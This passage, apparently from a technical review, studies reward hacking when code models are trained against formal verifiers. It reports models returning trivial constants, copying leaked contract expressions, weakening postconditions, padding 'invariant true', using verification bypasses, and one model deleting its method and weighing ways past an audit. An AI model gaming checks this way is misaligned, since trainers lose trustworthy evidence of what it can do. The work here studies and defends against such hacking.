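In this version, which they present as making the model reason instead of copying, condition 3 is logically equivalent to condition 1, and condition 4 to condition 2. The contract is now trivial, because none of the four conditions requires the result to be true, and a program that always returns false satisfies them all. The rewrite also leaves the leak in place. The program that GPT-4o copied from the leaky contract returns true only when both requirements hold, so it satisfies the new conditions too.

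Problem 160 has a similar fault. The task is to evaluate an expression such as 2 + 3 × 4, and a computable contract would have to contain an evaluator. Thakur and colleagues used a group of relations instead. One of these combines any two evaluated pieces with any operator, regardless of the order of operations, so the relations as printed accept 20 as well as 14 for this expression. Sosso and colleagues also report that this problem has a faulty helper.

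The two faulty examples show a practical disadvantage of non-computable contracts, though not that every such contract is weak. An author can run a computable contract on a few inputs to see which outputs it accepts, but checking a non-computable one requires a proof or careful reading.

CLEVER's contracts are also no longer difficult for strong models. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, the best agent produced verified implementations for 72 of the 78 tasks whose reference contracts and fixed components were sound. The agent could have copied some of these programs from the contract, as with the Fibonacci relation, or remembered them, since the HumanEval exercises have been public since 2021, so the result does not show whether it worked out each program itself.

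### Requiring imperative code

Gloeckle and colleagues instead left the leaks in the contracts and translated VERINA and CLEVER into Velvet, a framework that adds imperative programs to Lean. An imperative program changes variables step by step, usually in loops, whereas a functional program builds its result by combining functions. Most leaked answers in these benchmarks are functional expressions, so requiring imperative programs makes them much less useful.

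Under this rule, the program's main computation may use only constant-time operations. For `CountLessThan`, the model can no longer return the counting expression and has to write a loop with a counter. The loop invariant may still use the expression to help with the proof, for example by stating that the counter equals the count over the elements visited so far.

The verifier cannot enforce this rule, because Velvet programs can use any ordinary Lean function. A model can write a complete functional solution and wrap it in a method that returns its value, which Gloeckle and colleagues call functional leakage. This is broader than specification leakage because the solution need not appear in the contract and may come from Lean's library or from the model itself. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore put the rules in the prompt and had a language model judge whether each program followed them.

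Using a system that splits each proof into subgoals, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the VERINA tasks without the judge and 51.9% with it. Gloeckle and colleagues reviewed the programs that passed with the judge by hand and found them properly imperative. GPT-5 was prompted but not trained on the verifier's verdict here, so a model may take such shortcuts without any reward for them.

The gap of 23 percentage points may overstate or understate how often contracts leaked. It includes functional solutions that did not draw on the contract. Imperative programs are also harder to verify, because they need loop invariants, so some of the drop may come from honest attempts that failed. But GPT-5 may have replaced some of its functional solutions with loops that verified, and the gap does not include those tasks.

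The rule does not help with Farm-area, because the formula there is a few constant-time arithmetic operations and a program that copies it is acceptable. The rule is most useful where the leaked expression goes through a whole list or array. A trainer who adopts the rule also has to rely on a model's judgement for part of the reward, and so loses some of the certainty that made a verifier attractive.

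Zhao and colleagues also use a model as a judge, but theirs checks whether a verified program implements the algorithm the prompt requested. With this check, Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell from 55.84% (43 of 77 tasks) to 40.26% (31 tasks). The judge also rejects verification bypasses such as assuming a contradiction, so this drop doesn't measure leakage either.

### What a high score on VERINA measures

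Gloeckle and colleagues cite leakage as a reason to be cautious about Harmonic's score of 96.8% on VERINA. They write that Harmonic did not control for leaked specifications and that they could not examine its solutions. They consider it unclear how much such results reflect real progress in code synthesis.

Harmonic's post, which appeared before *WybeCoder*, shows that the score measures verification rather than code synthesis. Each of the 189 tasks came with a finished implementation, and Aristotle had to prove that the implementation met its contract or show that it did not. It proved 160 and disproved 23, for a total of 183. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) likewise presents the score as a result on the verification part of the benchmark. Aristotle did not write the programs, so it could not have copied one from a contract.

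Leakage can still affect a score of this kind, because a proof is much easier when the implementation and the contract contain the same expression. But the result provides no evidence about code synthesis, despite the post's title. Another company, Logical Intelligence, has since reported 100% on VERINA for its system Aleph. Interpreting that score also requires checking whether Aleph wrote the programs and how many of the contracts already contained them.

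### Syntax-guided synthesis

An older approach to program synthesis states explicitly what a solution may use. In syntax-guided synthesis, each problem has a logical specification and a grammar, and the synthesiser has to find an expression that satisfies the specification and that the grammar can generate. A standard example is the larger of two numbers. The specification can be

$$f(x, y) \geq x \;\wedge\; f(x, y) \geq y \;\wedge\; (f(x, y) = x \,\vee\, f(x, y) = y),$$

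and the grammar might allow only `x`, `y`, the comparison `<=` and if-then-else. The synthesiser then has to find something like "if `x <= y` then `y`, else `x`".

This specification is strong and doesn't leak. But even a leaky one, such as *f*(*x*, *y*) = max(*x*, *y*), would be safe with this grammar, because the grammar does not include `max`. Dafny's `ghost` keyword works similarly for a single function. Gloeckle and colleagues' rule about imperative code also restricts what a solution may use, but a model has to interpret that rule, whereas a parser can check a grammar and gives the same result every time.

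A grammar is harder to apply to a full programming language. Dafny programs can contain loops, recursion and new functions, so a model that cannot call a helper can define its own function with the same body. A trainer could forbid new functions too, but that would reject many legitimate solutions, since programmers often divide a hard problem into smaller functions.

Farm-area shows a limit that applies to any grammar. A suitable grammar would exclude `RemainingFarmArea` but would have to allow multiplication and subtraction, because the correct program needs them, so it would also allow *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1. A model that copied this formula would submit the same program as a model that worked it out, so a rule about the program's form can't be used to distinguish them. The trainer has to rewrite the contract or leave the task out of the training data. Tan later filtered out the leakiest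 tasks.

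## How training on the verifier's verdict exploited these weaknesses

Tan first trained a model on the unfiltered APPS tasks, with their weak and leaky contracts. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters. A much larger model would have been impractical on the eight graphics processors available, because training required sampling and verifying many long programs.

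Tan trained on 618 tasks and held back 265 for validation. The total, 883, is the size of the APPS set before Bursuc and colleagues applied their quality checks, so the run seems to have included about 200 tasks excluded from the benchmark's own experiments.

Each prompt contained an English description, the Dafny contract, any helper functions, and a method with an empty body. At every training step, the model wrote eight programs for each of 16 prompts. A script compiled each program with verification turned off, ran the verifier, and assigned the staged reward: 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 for the rest, including any that altered the contract or used a bypass. Tan switched off the penalty that many training set-ups add for drifting too far from the original model, so the run shows the reward's effect without that restraint.

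| | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 |
| Step 430 (best validation) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The two rewards moved apart in the last 70 steps. Tan interprets this as overfitting, which is plausible because the model had by then seen each training task about 13 times. The size of the gap is less certain because each step's training reward comes from a batch of only 16 tasks.

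### From reward to pass rate

The thesis's abstract describes a rise in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%. It is easy to misread this as the share of programs that verified, but the average includes partial credit. If a share $v$ of the programs verifies and a further share $b$ only compiles, the average reward is

$$R = v + 0.1\,b.$$

The largest possible $v$ is $R$ itself, when $b$ is zero. The smallest occurs when every program that fails to verify still compiles. Then $b = 1 - v$, and

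$$v = \frac{R - 0.1}{0.9}.$$

A reward of 0.581 therefore means that between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified, or 142 to 154 of the 265. The final reward of 0.539 means that between 48.8% and 53.9% verified. Before training, at most five of the 265 verified. So partial credit explains little of the increase, and the model learned to write programs that Dafny accepts.

### How Tan found the shortcuts

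The reward curve doesn't show what the accepted programs do. Tan had logged the model's full output for five validation prompts at every validation checkpoint and used these logs to look for the source of the gains.

Two measurements raised suspicion. The number of characters the model added to the file fell quickly, until accepted programs often consisted of a very short body or a single call. The similarity between each checkpoint's output and the final output for the same prompt rose early in training, which suggested that the model had settled on a few templates.

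Neither measurement proves that the model was hacking. The similarity must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where it compares the final output with itself, and it would also rise early if the model had settled on correct programs. A short program can also be correct, since the legitimate solution to Farm-area is one line of arithmetic. Reading the programs alongside the tasks showed the hacking. The model's program for Cowbell Packing returned 0, and its program for Farm-area called the function that the contract supplied. Tan also found programs that branched on a predicate containing the answer.

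Five prompts are less than 2% of the validation set. Tan doesn't explain the choice of prompts or say how many ended in a shortcut, so the share of the reward that came from specification hacking is unknown. Even if the five were a random sample and all ended in shortcuts, the true share across the validation set could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The model did use these shortcuts, but the logs aren't enough to establish that they account for most of the rise.

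### Whether the model also improved

Heavy use of shortcuts would not mean that the model had become worse at programming. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe training with two quantities: the share $p$ of answers that the verifier accepts, and the share $q$ of those accepted answers that are hacks. The share of answers that are both accepted and genuine is then $p(1-q)$. When the reward is rising, this share falls only if

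$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is what the model loses as its accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is what it gains from having more answers accepted.

In Tan's run, a program that calls a leaked helper is correct, so a program counts as "genuine" only if the model did the intended synthesis. At most five programs verified before training, and at least 142 did at step 430. Even if 95% of those 142 were hacks, about seven would be genuine, more than before training. The model's skill at the intended task would have declined only if nearly every accepted program was a shortcut. The published numbers are compatible with a large improvement in skill, a small one, or none.

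More detailed logging of the same kind would not settle this. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient in a training run has the same statistical distribution regardless of which accepted answers are wrong, because correctness affects training only through the verifier. No monitor that relies on this record alone can therefore distinguish a run with hacks from one without. A person who reads a program and understands the English task can supply information that the record lacks. The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose also adds such information, using correctness labels for a sample of accepted answers to correct the training update.

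### Programs that only compile

Tan describes a third pattern, in which the model converged on templates that compile but do not verify. These earn 0.1 instead of 1, but GRPO rescales rewards by their spread within the group, so in a group where nothing verifies, the small reward has the same effect as a large one.

Suppose only one program in a group of eight compiles. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so that program gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033, or about +2.65. A verified program would get the same advantage if the other seven earned nothing. On a task the model cannot solve, training therefore reinforces code that only compiles as strongly as it would reinforce a verified program.

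The effect reverses once some programs in the group verify. If two verify, three only compile and three fail, the advantages are about +1.72, −0.45 and −0.70. Training then discourages programs that only compile, though less than it discourages programs that fail. Compile-only templates should therefore be most common on hard tasks, and shortcuts should be most common on tasks whose contracts allow them.

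A program can compile without any progress on the algorithm or the proof, although rewarding compilation is reasonable because a verified program must compile. In a log from Tan's later multi-turn run, one failed attempt was only a pair of empty braces. It compiled, and compiling is the only requirement for the 0.1 reward.

### What the hack rate counts

The thesis defines a measure called the hack rate, but it does not cover the shortcuts in Cowbell Packing and Farm-area. Tan first defines a strict success as a program that verifies, leaves the protected parts of the task unchanged, and contains no forbidden construct. The protected parts include the method's signature, its types, and its preconditions and postconditions. The hack rate is the probability that a program which verifies is not a strict success:

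$$\text{HackRate} = \Pr[\text{not a strict success} \mid \text{verifies}].$$

| Program | Contract unchanged | No bypass | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell Packing, intended algorithm with a proof | yes | yes | strict success |
| Cowbell Packing, `result := 0;` | yes | yes | strict success |
| Farm-area, call to `RemainingFarmArea` | yes | yes | strict success |
| Any task, postcondition changed to `ensures true` | no | yes | hack |
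| Any task, with `assume false` added | yes | no | hack |

By this definition, the hack rate could be zero even if every accepted program were a shortcut. Programs in the last two rows also received no training reward, so the hack rate among fully rewarded programs should be close to zero anyway. The thesis does not report this rate.

The definition is still useful for catching tampering, which a script can detect without information about the task. Classifying the second and third rows as hacks would require information about the task and which parts of the work the model was supposed to do itself. Tan acknowledges that the filters cannot fully detect weak or leaky specifications.

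### Why exploitable tasks dominate early training

GRPO learns from a task only if the programs in its group receive different rewards. Consider a plain pass-or-fail reward, and suppose that each program for a task verifies independently with probability $p$. All $K$ programs in the group verify with probability $p^K$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. Tan therefore gives the chance of a useful group as

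$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

| Chance that one program verifies | Chance of a useful group of 8 | Useful groups expected in a batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 15.9 |

Weak and leaky contracts raise $p$, because the model can get a program accepted without finding an algorithm or writing invariants. If a task's contract is neither weak nor leaky and $p$ is 0.003, about one group in 42 is useful. If a shortcut raises $p$ to 0.5, nearly every group is useful. Early in training, the exploitable task therefore influences the model's weights far more often, even though both tasks appear equally often in the training data.

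An average pass rate can hide this imbalance. A model averages 2% if it has a 2% chance on each task, but also if it has a 50% chance on one task in 25 and no chance on the others. In the second case, all of the useful groups come from the few tasks the model can pass. If those tasks have leaky contracts, the model initially learns only how to use the leaks from the pass-or-fail signal.

The imbalance shrinks as the model masters the shortcut. When $p$ reaches 0.99, only about 8% of groups are mixed, so the exploitable task has little further influence. But by then the model may have learned a habit that it applies to other tasks.

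The formula covers only the chance that a group contains a signal. It doesn't determine which of several accepted programs the model will come to prefer. For two equally rewarded answers to the same prompt, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a rule for a simplified model in which each prompt has its own parameters:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V).$$

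Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the two answers, $N$ is the number of prompts, and $V$ is the chance that an answer to this prompt passes. The right side is positive whenever the first answer is more likely, so that answer's lead grows until $V$ reaches 1. A weak contract may accept both a constant and a full algorithm with a proof. A model that struggles with proofs is likely to write the constant more often before training, and if it does, training widens the difference.

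### Shared weights and repeated templates

In an ordinary language model, all tasks share the same weights, so an update from one task changes the output on others. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this sharing with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The network learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

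Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but when all 64 problems shared one, the average after training was 16%. Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the other problems too, and training on a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer made almost no difference.

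The ten runs behind the 16% average ended between 2% and 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. At the next higher learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Whether training amplifies a shared wrong answer thus depends on the learning rate. However, widely shared wrong answers ended up more common than unshared ones at every learning rate where training converged.

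This may explain the repeated templates in Tan's logs, because returning 0 and calling the function named in the postcondition are shortcuts that could both work on many tasks. The explanation is still a hypothesis. The thesis doesn't report how many of the 618 training contracts either shortcut would satisfy, and a network that multiplies digits is only loosely comparable to one that writes Dafny.

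### Did training create the shortcuts?

Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more frequent only if the model already produces it sometimes. The shortcuts may have been present from the start. As some evidence of this, Bursuc and colleagues noticed during manual inspection that off-the-shelf models, which had no such training, gave trivial solutions when the Dafny contracts were weak.

The most careful test of the question used unit tests instead of a program verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two ways on 250 short Python tasks. In one version, the reward came from the original test suites, which have about three tests per task and accept some wrong programs. In the other, it came from about 105 additional tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the groups of eight and the lack of a drift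 penalty.

The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, while the rest failed the additional tests but Zhang could not trace their failures to a verified bug. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed level from the first steps through step 400, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. On held-out tasks, the version trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 points behind the other version. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

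This is evidence that a weak checker does not always make a model hack more and more. It does not rule out what Tan reports, because the errors differed in kind. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts, and all 55 in the largest category were different. By contrast, a Dafny contract that accepts 0 allows a single shortcut that can work on many tasks. According to Li and colleagues, this difference may explain why some studies find that training amplifies hacking and others do not.

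Tan's thesis doesn't establish whether training in Dafny taught the model a new strategy or made a rare one common. The share of programs that verified rose from almost zero to more than half, so training changed the model's behaviour greatly. But the thesis does not report whether the few programs that verified before training were shortcuts, or how often the untrained model writes a constant or calls a leaked helper when sampled many times.

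### Filtering the tasks

Tan responded by filtering the training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated every Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the contract revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, and Tan used 919 for training and 230 for testing.

The filter printed in the thesis appears to contain an error. It requires a difficulty of at least 1, then gives two thresholds for `spec_faithfulness`, at least 2 and at least 1, and none for `spec_leakage`. The limit on leakage is therefore unclear, although Tan says some was deliberately allowed. The ratings come from a language model, and Tan does not compare them with human judgements in the thesis.

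The filter kept 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%), compared with 58% of the tasks from all other sources. That fits the suspicion that the first run used an unusually exploitable set of tasks. But the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the 71% removed from APPS is not an estimate of how many contracts were faulty.

A new run on the filtered tasks went much less well:

| | Training reward | Held-out reward | Share of held-out programs that verified |
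|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.003 | none |
| Step 120 (best held-out) | 0.197 | 0.247 | 16.3% to 24.7% |
| Step 150 (end) | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0% to 9.7% |

The last column follows from the staged reward, assuming one program for each of the 230 test tasks. A single verified program would have added 0.004 to the average, so the 0.003 before training must have come from programs that only compiled. An average of 0.097 would result if 97% of the programs compiled and none verified. The abstract reports this figure as a "verified pass rate" of 9.7%, but that is the highest the pass rate could be.

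The difference between the old and new rewards cannot simply be attributed to hacking, because the test tasks came from different sources and the filter had removed the easiest ones. The output format had also changed. The model now had to return its code as separate fields in JSON, a structured data format, and could lose the whole reward for a formatting error.

The group-signal formula explains part of the difficulty. With a starting $p$ of at most 0.003, about 2% of groups would contain both a success and a failure, so the model had very little to learn from except partial credit. The dataset was also small, with 919 training tasks, which Tan compares with the 17,000 mathematics problems used to develop DAPO. Removing the exploitable tasks made the reward more meaningful, but it also removed most of the tasks on which the model had been succeeding.

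Tan does not identify a cause for the fall in reward after step 120. Training and held-out reward dropped together, so this was not the overfitting of the first run. Tan suggests a curriculum that selects tasks the model solves some of the time and still excludes those with weak or leaky contracts. That would address the shortage of useful groups without bringing the shortcuts back.

### Four attempts with error messages

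In a final experiment, Tan let the model try each filtered task up to four times. After a failure, the next prompt contained the original task, the failed program and Dafny's error messages. A program that verified on the first attempt received a reward of 1. Each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth received about 0.42. The penalty for altering the contract or bypassing the verifier was now 0.5.

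By the end of training, the model verified 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts. The abstract presents this as an improvement from 9.7%, but the two runs differ in several other ways:

| | Single-attempt run | Multi-attempt run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
| Measure | Average staged reward | Share of tasks verified |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Up to 4 |
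| Before training | 0.003 | 5.4% |
| End of training | 0.097 | 31.1% |

Tan acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error messages. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the second run is a better measure of what training achieved, because the model, metric and number of attempts stayed the same.

Part of that gain came from learning the output format. The share of the model's attempts that were not valid JSON fell from about 70% to 1% or 2%. The share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, a much larger gain than in the share that verified, which rose from 1% or 2% to about 10%. The verified shares are lower than the 31.1% because they count every failed attempt separately.

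The extra attempts contributed little. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of these verified on the first attempt. In one successful repair, the model needed to show that it had found the maximum of an array. Its fourth attempt replaced an inadequate loop invariant with one stating that the current value occurs in the part already searched and that nothing there exceeds it. More often, the model submitted an empty or nearly empty program after a failure, as it did in 293 of the 558 episodes in the training logs that began with one.

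The reward may have encouraged this, because an empty body that compiles earns the same 0.1 as a serious attempt whose proof lacks one invariant. Ignoring length penalties, an empty body also earns more than a serious attempt with a syntax error. The reward still included the partial credit that produced compile-only templates in the first run.

It is also unclear how much of the 31.1% reflects the intended synthesis, because the filter had let some leakage through and the thesis does not report searching the verified programs for shortcuts. The result is probably more trustworthy than the 58.1% from the first run because the contracts were better on average, but it still measures only how often the verifier accepted a program.

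### Other training runs

The closest comparison is the run by Ma and colleagues, which also kept the contracts fixed. They checked for altered contracts and skipped proofs, so a constant that satisfies a weak postcondition would earn full reward in their run too. Their results neither confirm nor contradict Tan's finding.

Two other projects report a related problem in training runs where the model writes the specification itself. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained with Dafny exploited the verification reward by writing weak specifications that were trivial to satisfy. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true`, because an empty specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails. Both projects support the view that training on a verifier's verdict rewards weak specifications, but in both the model could write those specifications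 itself. Tan's model could only use weaknesses already in the data, and the main evidence for that narrower pattern is still one training run and five logged prompts.

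## When the model can write or change the specification

The verifier checks that the code satisfies its contract. A model that writes both can pass by improving the code or by weakening the contract, and weakening the contract is usually far easier.

Take a method that should return the largest element of an array. If its only postcondition is `ensures true`, any body that runs and stops without an error verifies, including `m := 7;`. An added precondition can do the same damage while the postconditions stay intact:

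```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length == 1
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The precondition admits only arrays with one element, so there is nothing to search. Someone who reads only the two `ensures` lines will miss this, because those lines describe the maximum exactly.

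The loop invariant `true` holds before and after every pass, but it gives the solver no information about what the loop computes, so a demanding postcondition still fails. Adding it therefore doesn't increase a pass-or-fail reward. It can increase the reward when a trainer gives partial credit for the share of obligations in the submitted file that are proved. A program that proves its one invariant but not its one postcondition then scores 1/2. If the model adds nine copies of `invariant true`, the score rises to 10/11, although the postcondition is no closer to being proved.

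A model can also leave every clause alone and use a verification bypass.

Larger programs have a partial safeguard against weak contracts. *SpecRL* explains that Dafny verifies a calling method against the contract of the method it calls, not against that method's code. If the postcondition of `Max` guarantees nothing, Dafny can't verify a caller that relies on the result being the maximum. If its precondition requires a one-element array, the caller has to supply one. Most programming exercises ask for a single method with no callers, so they lack this check.

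### An early case without training

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) encountered the problem in *AlphaVerus*, a system that never updated the model's weights. Llama 3.1 70B translated Dafny programs and their contracts into Verus. The system then used the translations that verified as examples in the prompts for later translations.

The full system filtered these translations first. It used fixed rules to search for bypasses and a model to compare each translation with its source. An "exploit model" then made 32 attempts to satisfy each new contract with trivial code, such as returning an empty array. If any attempt verified, the system discarded the translation. The final collection held 247 accepted translations and 579 contract-exploit pairs.

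Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filters and ran the system on 100 programs. One translation that used a bypass became an example, and the bypass soon spread to all the programs. Blocking it led to subtler failures, including contracts with small gaps. Selecting outputs by the verifier's verdict was enough to spread the bypass, even without gradient updates.

### Comparing the contract with a reference

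*Re:Form* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, reversed Tan's task. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the contract and loop invariants for finished Dafny code.

The first version of the reward depended only on whether the output compiled and verified. Models trained on it learned to leave out clauses they couldn't prove and to add ones that are always true. One published contract guarantees that 500 is at most 5000 and that the text "abc" equals itself. Another guarantees that a list has a length of at least zero.

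The researchers then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. Write $P$ for preconditions and $Q$ for postconditions. Dafny has to prove two implications:

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{gen}}, \qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{gen}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first comparison requires the model's contract to allow every input that the reference allows, so `requires a.Length == 1` fails against a reference that covers all non-empty arrays. The second requires any output that the model's contract accepts for such an input to also satisfy the reference. `ensures true` fails this comparison because it accepts every output. `ensures false` passes both comparisons, but no working program can meet it, so it fails ordinary verification.

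The results below are for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 512 held-out programs.

| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Plus reward for compiling and verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Plus reward for matching the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Training on the verdict alone raised the share of programs that verified by 29.7 percentage points, but raised the share of contracts that matched the reference by only 3.1 points. Compared with verdict-only training, the comparison reward lowered verification by 6.7 points and raised contract strength by 18 points. *Re:Form* says the share matching the reference kept falling during verdict-only training, but the reported figure ends slightly above the starting point. The verdict-only reward therefore seems to have added many weak contracts without reducing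 the number of strong ones.

The smallest model's results show most clearly that the verification rate was a poor measure of contract quality. With half a billion parameters, it verified 92.8% of programs under the verdict-only reward, marginally more than the model 28 times its size, so the rate didn't depend on the model's ability. Only 20.7% of the smallest model's contracts matched the reference.

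One printed example is a program that searches an *n*-by-*n* grid for a princess, marked `p`. The reference has a precondition that she is in the grid and a postcondition that the returned position holds a `p`. The model trained on the verdict wrote a postcondition that only requires each coordinate to lie between −1 and *n* − 1. The model trained on the comparison dropped the precondition and added a clause for a grid with no princess. As printed, the result is not strictly stronger than the reference, although *Re:Form* says it is. One clause applies when both coordinates are −1 and the other when neither is, so neither covers a position with exactly one coordinate of −1. For a 6-by-6 grid, the contract therefore accepts (−1, 5), which the reference rejects.

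The comparison also depends on how strong the reference is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references and Dafny verified them, but verification doesn't establish that they are strong. If a reference specifies only `result >= 0`, a contract that repeats it earns the full reward.

### Negative tests

*SpecRL* replaces the comparison with tests of the contract itself. The task is again to write a contract for existing code. Before training, a language model proposes inputs, a script runs the code on them and records the outputs, and the same language model then proposes wrong outputs for those inputs. The code is deterministic, so it can never produce these wrong input-output pairs, and an accurate contract should reject them.

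For a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty, four such tests are:

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| `[]` | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Contract A requires a non-empty array and guarantees a result no smaller than any element. Contract B has no precondition. It makes the same guarantee and adds that, for a non-empty array, the result is one of the elements. A test counts as accepted if its input violates the precondition, so excluding the empty array does not help A. B fails the last test because it does not constrain the result for an empty array.

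The reward is 0.05 for output that contains Dafny code, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of negative tests rejected. Contract A therefore earns 0.625 and contract B 0.875. Giving vacuous clauses zero doesn't entirely remove the incentive to write weak contracts. `ensures m >= -1` isn't vacuous, so it would earn 0.50 even though it accepts all four altered outputs, while a serious attempt whose proof fails earns 0.20.

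The graded score can keep improving a contract after the contract earns full reward for its comparison with a reference. For example, one method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract says that such an item exists if the method returns true, but it allows the method to return false for any list. It rejects two of eight negative tests. A model trained on the comparison reward added a condition that the method must return true if the first item has the name. This contract was stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, but it rejected only five tests. The model trained on negative tests applied the condition to every item, and its contract rejected all eight.

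The main evaluation used 232 Dafny programs that combine several programming-contest problems. All three versions below started from the same fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model and had eight attempts per program.

| | Fine-tuning only | Comparison with a reference | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs verified | 11.21% | 14.22% | 16.81% |
| Negative tests rejected | 21.35% | 19.98% | 27.00% |

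The improvements of 49.96% and 26.46% reported in the abstract are relative gains over fine-tuning. In absolute terms, each is between five and six percentage points, and the number of verified programs rose from 26 to 39. The stronger contracts probably led to the gain in verification, since callers in these programs depend on those contracts.

The rejection figures also include contracts that failed verification. With a single attempt, the trained model rejected 24.30% of tests but verified only 10.40% of programs, which would be impossible if unverified contracts counted as rejecting nothing. The distinction matters because a model can raise its rejection rate by writing demanding contracts that the code can't be shown to meet. A smaller model learned to do this when trained without the reward for verification. Its rejection rate rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but it verified fewer programs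 than before reinforcement learning.

A finite set of tests can miss a gap in a contract, as *SpecRL* acknowledges. A more basic limit is that the tests treat the code as the standard. If the code has a bug, the tests reward a contract that describes the bug. If a search may return any position where the key occurs, the tests penalise a contract that allows every such position, because the code returns only one. This approach suits the task of describing existing code, but it doesn't show whether the code does what somebody wanted.

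### Fixing the contract and auditing it

Ma and colleagues supply the contract with the task and require the model to return it unchanged. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read the errors, and submit several times.

The weighted partial credit described earlier, $\Omega$, counts a fixed set of obligations, so extra copies of `invariant true` add no credit. When the model writes code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25, so that the easy obligations can't account for most of a program's credit.

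An audit then runs on every submission. One part extracts the contract from the submitted file and compares it with the original clause by clause. Changes in spacing or comments pass, but a dropped postcondition or an added precondition fails. The other part searches for bypasses that weren't in the original file. Let $A$ be 1 if the comparison fails, $B$ be 1 if the model added a bypass, and $V$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the program and both parts of the audit pass. Each is otherwise 0. The score is

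$$s = \Omega - A - 3B + 2V.$$

For the search contract with its two postconditions, leaving the other obligations aside, the possible scores include:

| Submission | $\Omega$ | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves one of the two postconditions | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Proves both | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Replaces one postcondition with `true`, then verifies | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Uses a bypass, then verifies | 1 | −3 | −2 |

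An episode with no submission scores −1.5, and a bypass scores lower still. A weakened contract can score no higher than an honest program that proves nothing.

In one logged episode, the audit overrode the verifier's result. The model had to add loop invariants to a method that removes odd numbers from an array. Its first submission rewrote the loop and scored 0. The second was a genuine but incomplete attempt and scored 0.6. The third removed the method and its contract, leaving the file almost empty. The verifier accepted it because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit lowered the score to −0.6. The fourth restored the file, added the missing invariant and scored 3.

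The penalty for a bypass is large because models look for ways around the check. In one episode, the model worked out that no answer could satisfy the contract and added an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. On its next turn, the model considered whether different wording would get past the audit. The search for bypasses relies on a list of known constructs, so it can miss any that aren't listed. The comparison of contracts has a definite standard because it checks the model's contract against the original.

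At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the share fell to nearly zero during training. Not all of these failures were attempts to weaken a contract, since harmlessly rewriting a loop also counts as a failure when the task is only to add annotations. The share fell even though the penalty is weaker than it appears. An episode keeps only its best score, so weakening a contract carries no penalty if a proof of the original contract follows. GRPO also gives every token in the episode the same advantage, so a successful ending reinforces the earlier tampering along with the proof.

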